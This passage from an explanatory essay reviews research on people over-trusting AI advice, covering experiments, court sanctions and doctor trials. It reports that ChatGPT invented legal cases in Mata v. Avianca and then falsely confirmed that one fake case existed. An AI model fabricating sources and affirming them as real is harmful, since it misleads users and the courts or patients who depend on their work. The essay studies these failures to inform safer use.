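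Money also made people with AI 5 to 7 points more accurate. This may be partly because they consulted it less, asking for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders. But accuracy rose just as much when the advice appeared automatically, so people must also have rejected more of it. Some may have looked up the answers elsewhere, but the researchers did not record this.

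### Whether copying was unreasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to say "I don't know" can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They got no feedback during the task, and other chatbots may have given them good answers to similar questions. Someone who expects to be right 28% of the time alone, and thinks a chatbot is right 76% of the time, has good reason to copy its answers and feel 76% confident in them. The experiments show how badly this policy can turn out, but they don't show that it was foolish. No one has tested whether people are as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

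The measure of withholding also reflects more than humility. The researchers counted random typing as withholding, so some withholding may have been due to laziness, and an AI reply gives a lazy participant something to write. They also counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so a person could copy the AI while still doubting it, although the confidence ratings suggest that most people did not.

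None of the experiments varied the tone of the AI's replies. The replies were short, plain assertions, and some included invented details, such as a pentagram-shaped birthmark on a character's neck. No group saw the same wrong answers opening with "I'm not sure", so the experiments tested the effect of access to AI answers as they normally come, and can't show how much of it is due to confident wording. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people still accepted about half of the wrong replies that opened with "I'm not sure".

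The experiments also had no group that took advice from a person. Capraro told IBM Think, IBM's online publication, that the participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually move only part of the way towards a human adviser's view. That comparison comes from research on numerical estimates, where a person can move, for example, a third of the way from 40 days to 60. A choice between a crown braid and finger waves doesn't allow a partial move. And in Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing study, people who couldn't see a confident adviser's record gave up their own estimates almost entirely.

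### Confidence when half the answers are wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and an AI assistant that was right about half the time. Hidden instructions made the assistant confidently give either the right answer or the tempting one. In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven puzzles, and those with the assistant could consult it or ignore it.

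People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, and when they consulted it, they followed about 80% of its wrong answers. Their overall confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. Some of this increase was justified, because the assistant raised average accuracy by about 5 points, but confidence rose by nearly 12 points. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

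In a later experiment with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants, and also followed slightly more of its right answers. On the measure of discernment applied earlier to Park and colleagues' results, they scored about 1.2 and the others about 0.3. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. In the film experiments, money without feedback helped only a little.

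### Confidence in one's own judgement

Someone who copies an AI's answer and feels sure of it may only be confident in the AI. To test whether the AI's confidence also affects people's confidence in their own judgement, researchers have to ask people how sure they are before showing them its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *As Confidence Aligns*, an experiment with 270 people. Most of these researchers had also run the experiment with city photographs.

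Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 guesses alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each from 51% to 100%. For the middle 40, they gave their own guess and rating before seeing the AI's prediction and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was a conventional statistical model, not a chatbot. It was right on 32 of the 40 cases (80%) and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

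The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and 80.4%. The table shows how much this gap shrank compared with the first 40 guesses, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the gap varied between people).

| | While using the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| No feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Told after each guess whether it was right | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

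People's confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was taken away. Feedback reduced the shift but did not prevent it while people were using the AI. The shift was also small, as 0.42 is probably two or three percentage points, judging from the spread among people who used the AI as an adviser.

Other participants shared the decision with the AI or only watched it decide, but the shift did not differ significantly between roles. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), a summary from the researchers' university, concludes that seeing the AI's confidence was enough to influence people's own.

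### Learning from the AI or growing surer with practice

The experiment doesn't fully establish that the AI caused the shift. Everyone used the same AI, and no group made all 120 guesses without one. Most participants started less confident than the AI, so anything that made them surer, including practice, would have brought their confidence closer to the AI's.

Li and colleagues reply that some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident. But people who first give unusually high confidence ratings tend to give more ordinary ones later, even if nothing has influenced them. The gap also widened again slightly when the AI was gone, which is better evidence because practice alone would not explain it. Accuracy stayed the same throughout, so improvement does not explain why people became surer.

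A firmer test would randomly assign people to an AI that shows 60% confidence or one that shows 90%. Without that comparison, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) goes too far in saying that this and a related study establish confidence transfer as "a robust mechanism". The experiment also used percentages, so it did not test whether the word "definitely" in a chatbot's reply would have the same effect.

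If people do take on an AI's confidence, they can become worse calibrated even when the AI is well calibrated. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80%, but participants who were right 64% of the time would be overconfident at that level. While using the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving further towards its level would have made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its level would have improved their calibration.

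The effect was larger on decisions people made after seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI acted as an adviser, the gap between people's average confidence and the AI's was 7.9 points for their first guesses and 3.0 points for their final ones. Much of this narrowing could be reasonable, because people's first guess already matched the AI's in 69% of cases, and agreement from a more accurate source is a good reason to feel surer.

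### How borrowed certainty could harden into compliance

Suppose the payroll clerk's chatbot tells her that the firm owes nothing for an unfinished month, and she believes it. Over time, that belief could become a fixed habit of withholding the pay. This would happen in several steps, some better supported by evidence than others.

She first adopts the answer and feels sure of it. The film and puzzle experiments show this directly, at least for people who don't know that the AI is unreliable. It is less certain that she also becomes surer of her own judgement, because the income experiment found only a small shift and had no comparison group.

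Feeling sure could make people less inclined to check, but the evidence is indirect. Sah and colleagues' participants bought less feedback when their adviser was confident, and users of the invented chatbot "Theta" felt surer and less inclined to ask follow-up questions after reading an explanation. Neither result shows that people checked less because they felt surer. People can also check less when they feel less sure. The argument diagram that Villavicencio and colleagues tested made people less confident in their answers, yet they also opened fewer links and searched the web less.

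The effect probably depends on whether people become surer of themselves or of the AI. Koch describes a survey of 319 office and professional workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. In the income experiment, Li and colleagues likewise suggest that people who had become more confident in themselves accepted less of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. A clerk with more faith in her own judgement might therefore be more likely to resist the chatbot's next answer than one who is sure only that the chatbot is right.

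If she doesn't check, she is unlikely to learn that the answer is wrong. That follows almost by definition, unless someone complains. Without correction, Jones and colleagues' students found an always-wrong assistant as persuasive as an always-right one. Suppose that she applies the holiday rule several times. Then:

chance that the error survives = (1 − chance she checks × chance that a check finds the error)^number of uses

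If she checks 30% of the time and a check finds the error 80% of the time, the chance that the error goes unnoticed through five uses is 0.76^5, or 25%. If feeling sure halves her checking to 15%, the chance rises to 0.88^5, or 53%. Both figures depend on her being as likely to check the fifth time as the first. If each month without a problem made her surer of the rule, she would check less and less, and the error would go unnoticed even longer.

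Finally, she may repeat the rule to others as something she knows. None of these experiments tested this step, so it is an inference. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things, which suggests that people can mistake information they have looked up for their own knowledge. A colleague who hears the rule from the clerk would not see the warning that AI can make mistakes, and would have her good record as a reason to believe the rule. The clerk might also find it harder to change her mind after telling a former employee that the firm owes nothing.

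To test the whole sequence, researchers could have a chatbot give people wrong answers in different tones, then follow up with them some weeks later. They would need to record whether people had checked the answers, how sure of the answers they still were, where they thought they had learned them, and whom they had told.

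## Lawyers and doctors who acted on wrong AI answers

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit, a lawyer passed a chatbot's wrong answers to a colleague, who submitted them to the court. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. Mata's lawyers replied with a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel described how this happened in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

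Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the reply, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court. The firm's legal database, Fastcase, gave Schwartz limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. He had never used it before and thought it was a "super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and then to supply cases to support that argument. It produced summaries and excerpts with realistic case names, judges and facts, but no full decisions.

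| Date in 2023 | Chance to check | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Looking up the cases | Schwartz confirmed two in Fastcase and cited others from ChatGPT's excerpts alone |
| 1 March | Signing the reply under penalty of perjury | LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but opened none of the cases |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven | LoDuca forwarded this unread; Schwartz supposed that the cases were unpublished or hard to access |
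| 11–12 April | The court ordered copies of nine decisions | Schwartz realised that the court had probably failed to find them too |
| 25 April | Reading the copies before filing them | LoDuca signed a statement with eight attached, some only excerpts, and said that he could not find the ninth |
| 4 May | The court threatened sanctions | On 25 May, Schwartz admitted that ChatGPT had invented cases |

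Schwartz had also searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or the second, but he did not tell the court either time. Reading the excerpt should have made him suspicious. It starts with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, turns into a claim by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion.

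Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in the main legal databases. In his first sworn statement, he implied that he had asked before filing and that the answer had reassured him. Twelve days later, he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. The claim that ChatGPT's answer convinced Schwartz the case was real therefore rests on a statement he later contradicted.

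Confident wording can explain only part of what went wrong. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up", which is a belief about the kind of tool he was using. The legal format of the excerpts probably supported that belief more than any word like "definitely" did. There is no sign that LoDuca saw ChatGPT's replies before he signed the first filing; he relied on Schwartz, whom he had known for more than 25 years. By mid-April, Schwartz had strong reasons to doubt the cases, and Castel found that he consciously avoided confirming they were fake.

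Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up in March or April.

### More than 2,000 court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The database had 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and, according to the company Vaquill, 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States.

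On these figures, courts issued just under two such decisions a day in 2025. The database then grew by about five decisions a day from late December to mid-May, and at about the same rate from then until October. The problem seems to have grown sharply and then levelled off, although some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found later. The database also can't show what share of filings contain invented cases, because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that judges did not write about.

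Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by LawDistrict, a legal documents company, of 3,609 of these errors. About 53% were citations of cases that did not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Looking up a citation exposes only the first kind, so catching the others, almost half of the total, requires reading the decision. In 60% of the US cases, the person responsible had no lawyer, and so may have had no legal database or colleague to consult.

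Specialist legal tools reduce hallucinations but don't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents. It also mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

Courts' responses have ranged from warnings to ending a case. One judge removed the lawyers on both sides, as Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. LawDistrict found that similar errors could lead to very different penalties.

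One of the harshest court responses to false AI citations came in a trademark dispute described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The defendant's lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. When the court asked him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and he later submitted a proposed brief with yet another. He said he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026, Judge Failla entered judgment against his client without a trial, and in October the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

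Judge Failla held that even if the lawyer's explanation was true, he had broken the rules by submitting cases without reading them. By that standard, a lawyer can't excuse a false citation by saying that the chatbot sounded certain. Failla did not object to the use of AI.

### Doctors given planted errors

Court records cover only the failures that came to light. To measure how often professionals follow wrong advice, researchers have to control when the advice is wrong and record what people do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial that did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically.

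Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical resources. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
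| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of an error. If doctors in the second group did as well as the first group on the three unaltered cases, they made the right first choice in about 62% of the flawed ones, or about 54% using the adjusted difference. Doctors who read the flawed advice probably did worse than that, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

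The Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap could be the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), suggests this part may be small. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If good advice adds so little, most of the gap would be harm from bad advice. But the two trials used different doctors and cases, so this is only a rough guide.

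A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. In it, 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three models of different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

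The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case ratings, but only the ratings could help a doctor decide which recommendation to doubt. They may work less well outside the trial, because other models can perhaps recognise an error planted by a researcher more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves.

### When the right diagnosis is missing from the list

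In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used errors that a model made itself. They gave each of 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital five real cases of rare blood diseases. The doctors diagnosed each case alone, again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning.

The lists of diagnoses helped the less experienced doctors enough that their scores no longer differed significantly from the specialists'. But when the right diagnosis was missing from the list, the odds that a doctor's second answer was no better than the first were about 46 times as high as when it was included. The confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, probably because almost nobody improved when the right diagnosis was missing. Reading the model's reasoning did not help.

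Yu and colleagues' measure can't establish their conclusion that wrong outputs "often mislead physicians", because it combines doctors whose answers got worse with doctors whose answers stayed the same. A doctor who doesn't know the disease and sees ten wrong suggestions has simply received no help. The doctors also rated the wrong lists as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone was suspicious at the time.

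### Wrong advice without persuasive prose

Many radiologists followed wrong advice in an experiment where the advice contained no prose. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The suggestion was right for the first ten images, to build their trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Sánchez gives the share of images that the radiologists rated correctly.

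| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Like the trial with ChatGPT-4o, the experiment compared wrong advice with good advice, not with no advice. The system was also wrong far more often than those in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

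In a smaller experiment in Sánchez's review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The system displayed no prompt for these cancers, and readers seem to have taken the lack of one as a sign that no cancer was there.

Doctors also accepted wrong outputs from simpler machines in earlier work. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms, or heart tracings, that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

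Automation bias therefore doesn't depend on eloquent or emphatic wording, and removing "definitely" from a chatbot's replies would not eliminate it. It may not even depend on people thinking the advice comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

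But a bare category is still an assertion with no sign of doubt. Dratsch and colleagues did not test what radiologists would have done if the system had marked its wrong suggestions as uncertain. Written explanations may also add to the effect. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, and deferred especially strongly when explanations written by a language model came first.

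### What makes a check worth the trouble

Someone at work may follow an answer without much faith in it because checking costs them more than they expect to gain. A simple calculation separates the influence of wording from that of the workplace:

value of a check = chance the answer is wrong × chance the check finds the error × cost of the error to the person checking

Suppose the payroll clerk thinks the chatbot has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would find 80% of errors, and an error would cause her trouble worth £200. The check is then worth £8 to her. If it takes ten minutes and her time is worth £15 an hour, it costs £2.50, so she should check. A confident tone could lower her estimate of the chance of error to 1%. The check would then be worth only £1.60, and she would skip it.

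Her employer influences the other numbers. If the former employee bears most of the loss and the clerk expects an error to cause her only £10 worth of trouble, the check is worth 40p to her. A hedge that doubled her estimate of the chance of error would raise this to 80p, still well below the £2.50 cost of checking. But if the chatbot linked to the right paragraph of the handbook and checking took one minute, the check would cost 25p and be worthwhile again. People rarely do these sums, but the example shows how an organisation can lead staff to comply with a chatbot whatever its tone.

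Sánchez's untested hypothesis is that AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis because its output on images is easier to check. A doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. But people can skip even easy checks, as Schwartz did in *Mata* although he knew of free websites where he could look up a citation.

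Checking is harder for people who know less. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 German doctors training as general practitioners. One pointed out that noticing an error takes a certain amount of knowledge. Seven thought AI was more useful when no colleagues were nearby, but that its answers were then also more tempting to accept uncritically. One explained that a hospital doctor can just call a senior physician. These are impressions from a small group, not measurements, but they suggest that having someone to ask may matter as much as having time.

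Time pressure probably makes people check less, but that is conjecture here because none of these studies varied how much time participants had. Lack of time does not clearly explain *Mata*, since Schwartz had obtained an extra month to prepare the first filing and the lawyers later got another week to produce the cases.

Staff may reasonably assume that their employer has tested a tool before telling them to use it. This is conjecture, as no study here compared the same tool with and without an employer's endorsement. The closest evidence comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who used a run of ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility but had no comparison group without that run. Professionals may also use AI tools without an employer's endorsement. Schwartz found ChatGPT through press reports and his family, and the German trainees mostly used free applications on their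 own devices.

**Blame for overriding the system.** Doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a right one. Sánchez draws this dilemma from legal analysis, and no one has tested whether it makes doctors comply more. Doctors who expect more criticism for overriding the system than for following it have a reason to comply even when in doubt. Lawyers face the opposite incentive because courts punish them for trusting invented cases, yet filings that cite such cases have become more common since *Mata*. There might have been even more without the penalties.

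The court cases give direct evidence of how AI text gets passed on without its source, although they can't show how often this happens. LoDuca received a finished legal document from an experienced colleague, and nothing in it mentioned ChatGPT. The second filing attributed the excerpts to an unnamed "online database". Even the lawyers hired to defend Schwartz and his firm mistakenly listed three of the fake cases as authorities in a brief, though they soon corrected it.

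Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York lawsuit in which a filing still contained the chatbot's line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The lawyer named on it had let others use his court account to file papers he had neither written nor reviewed. In June 2026, the judge granted the other side's request for sanctions over later filings, many of which cited nonexistent cases.

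When someone passes on AI text in this way, the next reader can mistake the chatbot's certainty for a colleague's own knowledge. A hedge in the AI's answer could protect that reader only if the colleague kept it in. An employer could reduce this risk by having staff mark which parts came from AI and which sources they had opened, although none of these studies tested such labels.

### How often people check

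Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to chatbots outside experiments. They used a language model to classify 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's answer. In 368,644 of these, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that the user could have questioned. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those exchanges.

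That figure differs from the share of answers that people check, because it leaves out answers that got no reply, including those that users accepted and acted on. It also misses checks that users made in a handbook or on the web without telling the chatbot. It includes "Are you sure?" as a check, so Schwartz's question about *Varghese* would have been included. The people who shared these conversations publicly or agreed to have them collected may not be typical.

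How often users questioned answers also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Long technical conversations were much more likely to be in this group than long conversations about writing, perhaps because users quickly find out when a technical fix doesn't work.

The chatbots often referred to research, experts or reports but rarely gave users a link. Biswas and Lin's software detected such references in 31.9% of answers and a web address in 1.33%. A manual check suggested that about a third of the detected references were false alarms, which still leaves about 16 answers with a reference for every one with a web address. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved. A phrase like "according to official guidance" can make an answer sound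 checked even though the user still has to find the guidance.

The ratio of checks to acceptances was about 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty (for example, 22 checks instead of 20 for every 100 accepted answers). This is an association and may not be causal, because chatbots may hedge more on questions that people would have checked anyway. The features of an answer predicted what the user did next only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The topic, type of request and position in the conversation scored 0.59.

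Surveys can cover checks that don't appear in chat records, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* reports a survey of 2,000 UK workers in which 24% said they verified AI answers before going ahead, and 39% had acted on answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. The 39% can include only people who discovered the problem, so the true share is probably higher.

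The research company Censuswide carried out the survey for O'Reilly, which sells workplace training. O'Reilly reports that 35% of workers had received no AI training or guidance, and recommends more training as part of the solution. The doctors in the ChatGPT-4o trial had completed 20 hours of AI training and still did worse when the advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.
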